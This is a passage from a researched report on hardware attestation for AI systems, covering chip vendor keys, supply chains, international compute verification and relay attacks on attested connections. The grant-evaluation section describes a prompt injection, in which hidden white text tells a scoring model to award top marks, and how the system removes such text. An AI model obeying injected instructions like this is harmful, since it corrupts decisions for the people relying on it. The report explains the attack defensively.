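The chip's own attestation key is harder to replace. The chip derives it by hashing the root seed, which a break in ECDSA does not reveal, so new firmware could in principle derive a post-quantum key from the same seed. The firmware would need room for larger signatures, because a signature from ML-DSA-65, one of NIST's new standards, is 3,309 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA at the size AMD uses.

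The start-up code may be impossible to fix because it is permanent. It checks AMD's signature on the first firmware that loads. If that signature scheme were broken, an attacker could sign their own firmware with the highest possible version number and, as in Shen and Qin's first method, compute the keys for all versions. The attacker could then forge reports with the new post-quantum key too, because its secrecy would still depend on the old signature check.

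In an advisory on 2 December, the NSA (2026), which oversees cryptography for US national security systems, said that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It said that some equipment may need costly replacement, and advised buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant hardware roots.

AMD has already repaired a smaller failure of this kind. Its processors check a signature on every microcode update, and Matrosov and Pagani report that the check relied on a key copied from an example in a NIST publication. Google's researchers used this to forge updates that the processors accepted. AMD fixed the check with new firmware and microcode under higher version numbers. This was possible because the flawed check, unlike the permanent start-up code, could still be corrected by other code.

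### The move to post-quantum signatures

Chip makers have a strong reason to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, and that the government has moved its deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. But AMD's attestation keys still use ECDSA, according to Shen and Qin (2026), and the NSA tells buyers to verify each vendor's readiness themselves. Software can change faster, and *Notarized Agents* records that Attested Intelligence already includes ML-DSA-65 in its receipt design.

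The replacements may also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in production use. Otto reports that after further research in November, Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the long-term security of two NIST standards, including the one behind ML-DSA-65, though it had found no practical break. A chip with a post-quantum scheme fixed in its start-up code could therefore end up in the same position as today's chips. A safer design would require two firmware signatures, from schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

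Replacing a broken signature scheme doesn't protect the signatures already made with it. Anyone can forge reports under the old scheme, so the regulator again has to separate real January reports from backdated ones. The log still helps because it is built from hashes. If witnesses kept copies of its root hashes from before the break, a forger can't insert an entry into that earlier history.

The problem is worse for encrypted records. Sello publishes its receipts in a public log and encrypts them with another elliptic-curve method. If that method were broken, anyone who had copied the log could read every past receipt, and the service could not make them private again.

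The repair times in this table are rough estimates based on the cases above:

| What fails | Who is exposed | How anyone would find out | Time to repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software publisher's key or login, with a public log | Users of that publisher's software | The publisher sees a log entry it didn't make | About a day after discovery | Checking and re-signing releases |
| A cloud or platform vendor's key | Everyone who accepts the vendor's signature | Perhaps an alert customer | Days after discovery | Possible outages, and doubt about old reports |
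| Chip firmware, with the root seed still secret | Users of chips without the update | Researchers report the flaw | Months | Updates, restarts and rejected machines |
| One chip's root seed | Anyone whose verifier accepts that chip | Probably nobody would | About a day to block the chip, if anyone identifies it | One server |
| A permanent flaw that exposes a whole line's seeds | Anyone whose verifier accepts that line | Researchers publish the attack | No repair | Replacing every affected server |
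| A signing key whose hash is fused into machines | Owners of those machines | The thief or a researcher publishes the key | No repair | Replacing the hardware |
| A signature algorithm | Everyone who relies on it | Its discoverers announce it, or an attacker uses it | Months or years; never for permanent start-up code | New certificates, new software and some new hardware |

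## What depends on a single vendor's supply chain?

When a chip has a flaw, its owner has to wait for the chip maker, because nobody else can sign corrected firmware or certify a new key. The chip maker can also undermine attestation even when nobody attacks the chip, by making a mistake, withdrawing a service or obeying a government.

### One accelerator, from design to retirement

Suppose the finance chatbot's developer runs the filter model on an Nvidia GPU, in a server with Intel processors, so that the attestation covers the model too. A few companies control the stages of the GPU's life:

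| Stage | Who controls it | How attestation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | A flaw in the signing circuit affects every chip of that model |
| Fabrication | TSMC | The factory alters the chip, or stops making it |
| Key injection | Nvidia and its manufacturers | Someone copies the keys on their way into the chips |
| Certificates | Nvidia | Nvidia certifies a key that is not in a chip, or refuses to certify a real one |
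| Firmware signing | Nvidia | Nvidia signs firmware that reports false measurements |
| Online verification | Nvidia or Intel | The service goes down, or returns a false verdict |
| Revocation lists | Nvidia and Intel | A stolen key is missing from the list, or a sound one is on it |
| End of support | Nvidia and Intel | Fixes and fresh certificates stop, though the chip still works |

Nvidia has no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes GPUs for Nvidia and AMD, and AI chips for Google and Amazon. A customer who buys from another chip designer to avoid relying on Nvidia will usually still rely on TSMC.

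Secrets such as the private key in a GPU's fuses can be hard to protect in a factory. Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, a guide for the Tegra chips used in cars and robots, warns that the factory floor may not be very secure. Nvidia therefore has manufacturers keep the fuse data encrypted until it reaches the chip. The encryption key is stored in both the manufacturer's HSM and the chip's permanent memory. Manufacturers share this key, though a manufacturer can ask for its own.

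Intelligence agencies have targeted this stage before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how US and British intelligence broke into Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, in 2010 and 2011 to collect keys on their way to phone companies. Gemalto said the agencies had probably attacked it but denied that they stole keys on a large scale.

Manufacturing facilities can also hold the power to certify devices. For the network switches in its AI racks, Nvidia keeps a root key in a central service and an intermediate key at headquarters, and gives each manufacturing facility its own key for certifying devices directly. This lets the root key stay out of daily use. But someone who stole a facility's key could certify switches that don't exist, and Nvidia could stop this only by revoking that key, which would also disqualify the genuine switches it had certified.

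Firmware signing is more centralised. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how the driver on newer Nvidia GPUs passes a firmware image and its signature to a security processor, which checks them before starting the image. This blocks forged firmware, but not malicious firmware that Nvidia has signed. If the malicious code were in the part that takes the measurements, the GPU could report any hash. Nvidia has also encrypted some firmware since the Turing and Ampere generations, which makes it harder for outsiders to examine.

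### When the vendor's service stops

When Intel introduced SGX, verifiers sent their evidence to an Intel attestation service, which checked that the signature came from a member of a valid group of Intel processors. Anyone running a commercial application needed a licence. Intel could therefore turn a customer away or stop checking evidence for everyone, and it has since retired the service.

Intel says it offers an alternative partly because some customers had parts of their networks that couldn't reach the internet, and some were wary of leaving trust decisions to a third party. Under the newer method, Intel issues ordinary certificates and customers can do the checking themselves.

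Intel shut down the older attestation service in April 2025. Developers had to rewrite applications that used it, and some older processors couldn't switch because they lacked a feature the new method needs. Those processors could still run programs but could no longer prove what they were running, even though nobody had stolen their keys.

The newer method still needs Intel, though less often. According to Intel's *infrastructure setup*, the files that tell verifiers about patch levels and revoked certificates expire 30 days after download. If Intel stopped publishing them, strict verifiers would reject every Intel machine within about a month. Intel couldn't easily withhold them from just one customer, because the files carry Intel's signature and anyone can pass on a copy. It could more easily single out a customer through the certificates for individual machines. If Intel refused to issue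 new ones to a company under sanctions, the company's servers could not prove that they had the latest fixes.

AMD can't easily revoke a single chip's certificate, because it gives every chip's certificate the serial number zero and standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number. AMD could revoke the intermediate key above them, but that would disqualify the whole product line. A verifier who wants to reject a single AMD chip therefore has to block its hardware identifier.

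### What the chip makers keep

The Ritual engineer goes further in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* and argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every processor they sell, because they need those keys to issue certificates. The post calls this speculative, but the companies' own documents support it for AMD and partly for Intel.

AMD will certify a chip's key even for firmware it hasn't released yet, so that customers can prepare for an update. To write such a certificate, AMD needs a public key that the chip itself has not yet computed. For Milan and Genoa chips, a request contains three version numbers from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, so each chip has

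128 × 128 × 128 × 256 = 536,870,912

possible keys. AMD could have calculated all the public keys in the factory and destroyed the secret behind them. But at 96 bytes per key, the list would fill about 52 gigabytes for every chip sold. AMD doesn't say what it keeps, but it's much more likely to have a secret from which it can derive any of these keys.

AMD openly keeps seeds for cloud companies' signing keys. Its *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a separate 256-bit seed for each company's machines in each product line. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), AMD's key service encrypts what it sends to a server with a transport key derived from a secret unique to that server's chip. AMD must therefore have that secret or something derived from it. The service's hardware security modules (HSMs) don't stop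 AMD itself from using the keys.

An SGX processor has two root secrets, and Intel appears to know only one of them. Programs use the first to seal data, which means encrypting it so that only the same chip can read it again. Intel says that it generates this secret at random, burns it into the chip's fuses and then removes all traces of it. The chip's attestation keys are derived from the second secret. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for another company's data-analysis product, states that Intel knows this one. Intel's own interface supports this, because it can issue certificates for a single-processor machine without the operator first registering any keys.

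The processors in a multi-processor server agree on shared root keys after installation. If the operator registers the server directly with Intel, Intel stores these keys. If the operator instead sends the server's details with the first certificate request, Intel derives what it needs and immediately discards the root keys. The certificate's CachedKeys flag shows which procedure was used, so a cautious verifier could accept only servers whose keys Intel says it discarded. Even then, Intel has the keys briefly, and outsiders can't confirm that it deletes them.

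| Secret | Does the chip maker keep it? | What someone with a copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| AMD chip's root secret | Very probably, in some form | Forge that chip's reports, and perhaps decrypt stored data |
| AMD seed for a cloud company | Yes | Forge reports for that company's servers in one product line |
| Intel sealing secret | Intel says no | Decrypt data that programs sealed on that chip |
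| Intel attestation secret, one processor | Yes, according to Sharemind | Forge that machine's reports |
| Intel root keys, several processors | Depends on how the operator registered | Forge that server's reports |

The first row includes stored data because AMD lets a virtual machine derive encryption keys from the same secret used to sign its attestation reports. Intel's design is safer in this respect because it uses a separate secret for sealing.

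The Ritual engineer fears that a government with the chip maker's keys and the cloud operator's help could defeat a TEE completely. Such a government could certainly impersonate a TEE. The operator could redirect new users to an ordinary server, show them a forged attestation report and read everything they sent. But the root keys wouldn't decrypt the memory of a machine that was already running, because the processor generates separate keys to encrypt memory.

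A chip maker that doesn't hold its chips' secrets could still certify a false key, as Apple could for its servers. That would leave more traces than using a retained key. A public log of certificates could expose the false one, because it would show either an extra chip or a second key for an existing chip. A report signed with a retained key looks exactly like one the chip signed, so neither a log nor a list of approved servers would catch it.

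### What Nvidia alone certifies

In 2026 Nvidia's chips probably provide more than half of the world's AI computing power, with Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei making most of the rest. Anyone who wants to attest a GPU has fewer options. PAL\*M, KNOX and Phala's cloud all use Nvidia GPUs, as do Meta's and Tinfoil's private AI services.

Nvidia runs its own certification system for its devices, including GPUs and network cards. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* extends it to the switches in its Vera Rubin racks. The same system signs the reference values that verifiers compare with a device's report. In RFC 9334's terms, Nvidia supplies the endorsement and the reference values, and is also the verifier for customers who use its attestation service.

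A signature from Intel does little to limit this power. It shows that measured software collected the GPU's report, but Intel has no evidence of its own about what the GPU was running. If the GPU's report is false, Intel's processor will still sign a document that contains it.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers and hostile states.

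The Chinese government also had reason to discourage purchases because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips. But Nvidia couldn't prove its denial. Its designs are secret, so Chinese engineers could test an H20 for months and still not rule out a hidden command. An attestation report wouldn't rule one out either, because relying on the report requires trusting Nvidia's own key.

The worry about tracking had some basis. In May 2025 US senators had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In December Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs, including their location. The chatbot's user would welcome proof that a GPU is in a guarded building, but a Chinese buyer might see the same feature as surveillance.

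Governments have used companies to get around encryption before. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2013 a US court ordered the email provider Lavabit to hand over the private key that protected all its users' connections, although investigators wanted only one user's data. No similar order against a chip maker is publicly known.

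### Verification between rival states

Such an order would matter most if states used attestation to check one another. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train AI models above a certain size without safety tests. American data centres could offer attestation reports as proof, but those reports would come from Nvidia, Intel and AMD chips. China would have to trust that the US government had not asked any of these companies to forge a report. The United States would have the same difficulty with Chinese data centres that used Huawei's accelerators and processors from Hygon, a Chinese company with its own version of AMD's technology and its own root key.

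Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable, and calls chip makers' control over keys the biggest open question. The state under inspection may also have physical access to its servers before any inspector arrives.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, so that an agreement wouldn't depend on the chips alone. They list untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for the first layer. The other five depend on the chip maker much less:

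| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Dependence on the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips keep of their own activity | Almost complete |
| Network taps | Separate devices that intercept data passing between chips | Low, if both states have vetted the devices |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, checked against declared work | Low |
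| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | None |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | None |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | None |

The best-known version of the second layer is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a separate security processor beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. The processor monitors incoming and outgoing data and compares it with what the operator has declared. According to Baker and colleagues, some network taps could be added to existing chips, though the strongest would need new hardware around the accelerator.

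The security processor also depends on a manufacturer, but it can be a much simpler chip than a GPU. It doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, so two rival states would have more factories to choose from and a better chance of inspecting the finished chip. They could also require both governments to approve every firmware update.

None of this is ready for use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it wouldn't help anyone check a single chatbot.

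### European doubts

European governments have a milder version of the same problem. Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American, and their keys certify most of the systems described so far. ANSSI's SecNumCloud label requires cloud providers to protect their customers from non-European laws, but European providers with the label still run Intel and AMD processors. American courts can therefore reach the keys at the top of a French company's attestation chain, even if the company keeps its staff and buildings out of their reach.

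A French operator still gives a hospital a good deal of protection, because someone with a forged Intel report would also have to redirect the hospital's traffic to impersonate its server, and the operator has no reason to help. The more serious danger for Europe is that the US government could forbid a chip maker to supply a particular customer with certificates or firmware, which no French operator could issue instead.

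### Open designs, inspection and keys from the silicon

Buying from several chip makers protects against one company's error or refusal, especially if the verifier requires signatures from more than one root. This protection is limited because TSMC manufactures chips for most of these companies, and few GPUs other than Nvidia's can attest to their state.

A second remedy is to publish the design of the component that measures and signs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a root-of-trust block that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. OpenTitan is an open design for a complete security chip, and Chromebooks already use it. Researchers can study these designs before anyone manufactures them, while designers can still correct a mistake such as Milan's writable fuses.

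The vendor still controls the keys when a design is open. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, written for chip manufacturers, says that a device with Caliptra isn't fully operational until someone has programmed its fuses and given it an identity certificate. The rest of an accelerator with a Caliptra block can remain secret, and publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

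Inspectors could test that by taking samples. Suppose one chip in every 100 has a hidden alteration. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random will find at least one altered chip with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Sampling chips would work well against a kill switch meant to disable whole data centres. If only one chip in 100,000 is altered, the chance of finding one falls to 0.3%. This makes sampling a poor defence against forged attestations, because a single altered chip can sign reports about many machines.

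The inspector also has to recognise the alteration. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* mentions IRIS, a non-destructive way to image chips using infrared light, which passes through silicon. The images are too coarse to show every transistor in a modern processor. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as an unsolved research problem. Even a perfect match would not reveal whether someone had copied the key before it went into the fuses.

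A physically unclonable function (PUF) produces a key from tiny differences between transistors that the factory can't control, so no one has to put a key into the chip. For example, some memory cells usually start up as 0 and others as 1, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. A few cells change between start-ups, so the chip needs a way to correct errors.

Suppose five cells start up as 10110, and the chip uses them to hold one secret bit, which is 1. The chip repeats the bit five times to get 11111, compares this with the cells' values, and stores a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 01001. At the next startup one cell changes, and the chip reads 10010. Comparing this with the stored string gives 11011. Most of these digits are 1, so the chip recovers the secret bit. The stored string doesn't reveal the bit, because it would also fit cells reading 01001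 and a secret bit of 0.

The maker never has to handle such a key, so it has no copy to lose or surrender. Some programmable chips already contain PUFs. AMD's Zynq UltraScale+, for example, uses one to encrypt other keys. Using PUFs for attestation is further off. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year research programme to build a PUF that signs, and a plan for a complete open TEE that still needs a feasibility study.

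PUFs would stop a dishonest vendor from forging reports with a chip's existing key, but the vendor could still certify a false key. PUFs and a public log of certificates would together make it much harder for a vendor to cheat unnoticed.

### The case for one large vendor

Relying on a single vendor also has advantages. Researchers study popular chips far more closely than obscure ones. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes a review by two Google security teams, who found, among other flaws, one that leaked private data and another that revealed a virtual machine's launch secrets. A small chip maker might never attract such a review, and its clean record could mean only that nobody had looked. Large vendors can also afford to guard their keys properly and to issue fixes for years after a sale. MSI and Clevo, which are much smaller,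 lost firmware keys they could not replace.

Adding vendors can even increase the risk, unless the verifier requires several of them to agree. If it accepts a signature from any one of five vendors, and each has an independent 0.05 chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A single vendor with a 0.1 chance of failing would be safer.

When one supplier serves a whole market, a single mistake can affect all of it, and even close scrutiny can miss the mistake. Four years after the Google review, Shen and Qin found that Milan chips left their fuses writable. In 2017, researchers found that security chips from Infineon, a large German manufacturer, generated RSA keys so badly that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. The chips had passed formal security evaluations, and the flaw affected TPMs as well as about 760,000 Estonian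 identity cards.

Reviewers also look for errors in code and circuits, which tells them little about who can use a company's HSMs or what orders the company has received. The user of a finance chatbot is more at risk from an error than from a conspiracy, and is probably better off with a large vendor whose products many people have tried to break. That testing is much less useful to two rival governments that each suspect the other of controlling the vendor.

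## What does a valid attestation leave unproved, whatever the root?

Even if the vendor is honest, its keys are safe and its chips have no flaws, the finance chatbot's user can receive a report with a valid signature and the expected measurement hash and still get unfiltered advice. The signature guarantees only that a genuine machine computed the hash. The hash might leave out a setting that turns the filter off, or the user might be connected to a different machine. The developer might answer other users from machines it never attests, or the filter might be bad.

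### Settings and files outside the measurement

A filter might give each reply a risk score between 0 and 1 and block any reply that scores above a limit, which it reads from a settings file. It works with the limit at 0.5, but if the limit is 2, it still scores every reply and blocks none. If the machine measures the program but not the settings file, the measurement is the same in both cases. Proof-of-Guardrail avoids this by measuring the filter together with its settings.

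Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp had several gaps like this before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how the main ones worked and what Meta did about them.

The machines loaded some settings, called environment variables, after taking the measurement. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load chosen code into the programs it starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta's software now accepts only letters, digits and a few symbols in these settings, and it rejects dangerous variables. The settings can still vary without changing the measurement, so users depend on the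 quality of this check.

The measurement also left out the hardware tables that the host supplies, which would have allowed attacks like BadAML. Meta wrote a bootloader that checks signatures on the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

WhatsApp's app also read the firmware version from the attestation report instead of from AMD's certificate. Compromised firmware could have written any version number in the report, so AMD's versioned keys gave no protection. Meta changed the app to check the certificate and require minimum versions.

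The reports also contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into one TEE and stole its report and connection keys could have set up a fake server anywhere and used the old report indefinitely. Meta responded by including in each report the random value the app sends when it opens a connection.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly. It did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. Outsiders could not rebuild Meta's software images to confirm what a measurement stood for, and Trail of Bits says this remains difficult despite some progress.

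Changing the root would not close most of these gaps, because any root would sign the same incomplete measurement. The finding about hardware tables would not count as a flaw on AWS Nitro, but only because Nitro's users already trust the hypervisor. One high-severity finding, however, concerns whose signature to accept. heise online's *Writing Help* explains that the attestation wasn't tied to processors that Meta controlled, so an attacker could have used any SEV-SNP processor compromised elsewhere. Meta has since added controls on which processors to trust and publishes the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs.

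### A genuine report from a different machine

A nonce shows that a report is new, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. An attacker who can intercept the user's traffic can exploit this with a relay attack:

1. The user's app opens a connection and sends a nonce. The attacker answers in place of the server.
2. The attacker opens a second connection, to the genuine server, and passes on the nonce.
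3. The genuine server returns a valid report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the app, which accepts it and sends the user's data to the attacker.

In a related attack, called diversion, an attacker redirects the connection to another genuine machine with the same measurement, perhaps one whose memory they can tap. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, reports diversion attacks on Intel's protocol for attested connections and on a draft IETF standard.

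Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden also led the main work on relaying. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examines systems that attest during the opening handshake of TLS 1.3, when the two sides agree on keys. TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol that encrypts web connections. Developers tie the report to the connection by putting a value from the connection into the report's user-data field.

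The team tested four such values: the random number in the client's first message, a separate nonce for the attestation, a value computed from the client's first message, and the server's public key. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to analyse each value alone and three combinations. They found relay attacks against all seven.

These attacks require no secrets if the report contains only a nonce. They are much harder if it also contains the server's public key, a common design, because the attacker then needs the matching private key. Even a perfect root does not protect that key, because it is separate from the attestation key. Ordinary software inside the virtual machine usually generates it, and a bug may leak it. If the operator installs the key while the machine is running, someone else may have a copy.

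An attestation report authenticates only the public key and doesn't show how the software generated the private one. If the software used poor random numbers, an attacker might guess the private key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, note that some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while signalling success. They know of no attested connection that this flaw has broken.

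The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, and it affected several products:

| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | New design in version 0.9.0 |
| Prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived in July 2026 |
| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026 |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Security notice in July 2026; still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |
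| Meta's Private Processing | Changed the value in the report; still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |

Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain the fix in Cocos AI. The server now puts this value into the report:

H(public key, *E*)

Here *E* is a number that TLS derives from the connection's secret keys and the user's nonce. Both ends of a connection compute the same *E*. A relay uses two connections, so the user computes *E*₁ and the genuine server computes *E*₂. The hashes differ, so the user's software rejects the report. Even an attacker who has stolen the server's private key can't make the two numbers match without breaking the key exchange.

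The user's software still has to make the comparison correctly. In August Cocos AI published two more security notices, both rated critical. In one case, its software could accept an AMD report with an empty user-data field, so nothing tied the report to a connection.

Meta's fix for the missing nonce was one of the seven designs that failed, and attacking it requires no stolen key. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the whole handshake instead. By September, Meta's specification combined a nonce with the server's public key, a design that Sardar and colleagues still consider vulnerable. Meta's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), has a new version dated 20 October 2026, so their verdict may not apply to the current design.

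Sardar wants SEAT, the IETF working group for attested connections, to require attestation after the handshake, when the two sides already share secret keys that they can tie the report to. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, so Sardar has a stake in the outcome. Anyone can rerun the ProVerif analysis, but the claim that earlier attestation only adds needless complexity is one side's opinion in a continuing argument.

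The IETF group has not settled the question. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July, but a successor that also attests during the handshake is still under discussion. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that the group has adopted only a document on goals and use cases. The two rival protocols were still individual proposals in September, when new versions of both came out a day apart.

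Attesting after the handshake creates another risk, because an app might send private data over the new connection before the attestation result arrives. Paul Wouters raised this in November 2025, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) offers a remedy that puts a gate on the user's side of the connection. The app sends its first message as usual, and the server attests while the handshake continues. The gate holds everything else the app sends until the attestation report passes, and drops that data if the report fails.

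A second root helps somewhat here. Sakurai argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack, and a list of approved machines excludes such machines. Guarded buildings also make it harder to steal a connection's private key by tapping memory. But in a relay the report comes from the genuine machine and passes the list check too, so the list can't stop a relay that needs no stolen key or one that uses a key leaked by a software bug.

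A dishonest chatbot developer could carry out the relay itself, taking reports from a filtered enclave and replies from an unfiltered server. Proof-of-Guardrail prevents this by including a hash of the reply in its reports, though a relay could still read the conversation.

### Work on machines that nobody attests

A single server can run many virtual machines, some confidential and some not. Each attestation report describes the virtual machine that requested it and the firmware underneath, but not the others on the server, whose memory the hardware deliberately keeps separate. A chatbot developer could run the filter in two virtual machines and leave it out of eight others on the same server. The reports from the first two would be true, but a regulator who saw only those might wrongly conclude that every user was getting filtered replies.

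A single conversation may pass through unattested systems, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, whose models ran outside the enclave. Gloria Z points out that this also affects privacy, because if an agent in an attested enclave sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic can read them. WhatsApp had a related problem before launch because the programs running its language models did not verify Nvidia's attestation of the GPUs.

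A small unattested share can be enough to break an agreement on training. Gloria Z's post estimates what a company with 10,000 GPUs could do with 1% of them. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 100 hidden GPUs perform 10¹⁷. Reaching 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the GPUs run at full speed throughout. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the job would take about 290 days. 10²⁴ operations is about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and well below what it takes to train a frontier model. The company could show valid reports from the other 9,900 GPUs the whole time.

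Chip makers could make work harder to hide by building chips that refuse unapproved work or record everything they do, but inspectors would still need a complete count of the chips. A cloud operator's key could also help, though less, because the operator knows which machines each customer rents and could sign a full list of them. That list would leave out machines the customer keeps elsewhere. A software signing key helps even less, since a developer can choose not to sign anything about the hidden work. Network taps and power measurements address the problem more directly because they can reveal work that the operator never declared.

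### A policy that runs correctly and still fails

An attested filter can still miss many unsafe messages, as Llama Guard 3 did in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) discusses a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but applicants want evidence that the agency applied the rules it declared.

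Bicakci's system runs the model in a TEE and signs a record for each application. The record contains a hash of the original file, a hash of the text the model received, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the scores. An appeal board can use this record to detect whether someone switched the model or changed a score afterwards. Bicakci says the record does not prove that a score is fair or scientifically correct.

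An applicant might also use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to award top marks. If the model followed the instruction, the attestation would still be valid, because the approved model did process that document. The system therefore removes hidden text first and records anything suspicious. This cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the attestation does not prove that the agency did it properly. An auditor with the original file could repeat the cleaning and compare the hashes.

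Property attestation, the approach behind PAL\*M, gives users some evidence about quality. An ordinary report might show that a model with a certain hash produced a reply, but not whether that model has passed any tests. The developer may have published good results for an earlier version. PAL\*M can attest an evaluation in the same way as fine-tuning or a query, so the signed report ties the result to a particular model and test set. A verifier can also link several reports together:

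| Attested operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Model A and a safety dataset | Model B |
| Quantization | Model B | Model C |
| Evaluation | Model C and test set T | Catches 97% of unsafe messages |
| Answering a user | Model C and the user's message | The reply |

In this invented example, the hash of Model C appears in the last two reports, so the user knows the model that passed the test also wrote the reply. The quantization report could also address the problem Liu and Tsai found, because it links the rounded copy to the original without anyone having to repeat the conversion.

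The verifier does not have to be present when the operation runs, and the company can request the evidence once and show it to several regulators. But Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to supply reference values. For instance, someone has to confirm that the hash of test set T belongs to a recognised test and not to an easy one that the developer wrote. The developer could also run 50 genuine tests and publish only the best result.

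A good result on a fair test still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a filter fails on 0.6% of unsafe messages. Its chance of making no mistakes on a test of 500 messages is

0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So this filter would get a perfect score about one time in 20. If the chatbot then received 100,000 unsafe messages a day, about 600 would get through. Many more could get through if attackers used tricks that were not in the test. A stronger root makes the test result harder to fake, but the test is still no better a guide to what users will do.

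### Better measurements or a better root?

Some engineers conclude that the root gets too much attention. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* argues that measurement hardware is everywhere, while the infrastructure to verify the measurements is missing. Almost every business laptop and server has a TPM, but its register values are of little use to an owner who doesn't know what they should be.

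Trail of Bits likewise blames the problems at WhatsApp on implementation and deployment, not on fundamental flaws in TEEs. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues similarly that relay attacks broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software and has an interest in saying so, but Sardar's results support it. Moving from AMD's key to Intel's would not have prevented any of the relays.

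Attacks on the measurement can also be easier than attacks on the hardware. An insider at Meta could have changed an environment variable without touching a server, whereas DDRop requires a visit to the machine and a custom circuit board. Publishing code also helps because reviewers' work on the source remains useful if the developer has to switch to another maker's chips.

Sardar and colleagues call attested connections one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare the 7.5 severity score of the flaw they report with lower scores for several hardware attacks, such as 5.9 for FABRICKED. The comparison favors their argument, because the key-extracting attacks WireTap and TEE.fail, which chip makers consider out of scope, have no scores.

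Better measurements also can't make up for a broken root. Anyone who can forge reports can copy the correct hash from the developer's public log. The blog Unmitigated Risk also makes this point and describes the hardware root as having "a demonstrated shelf life".

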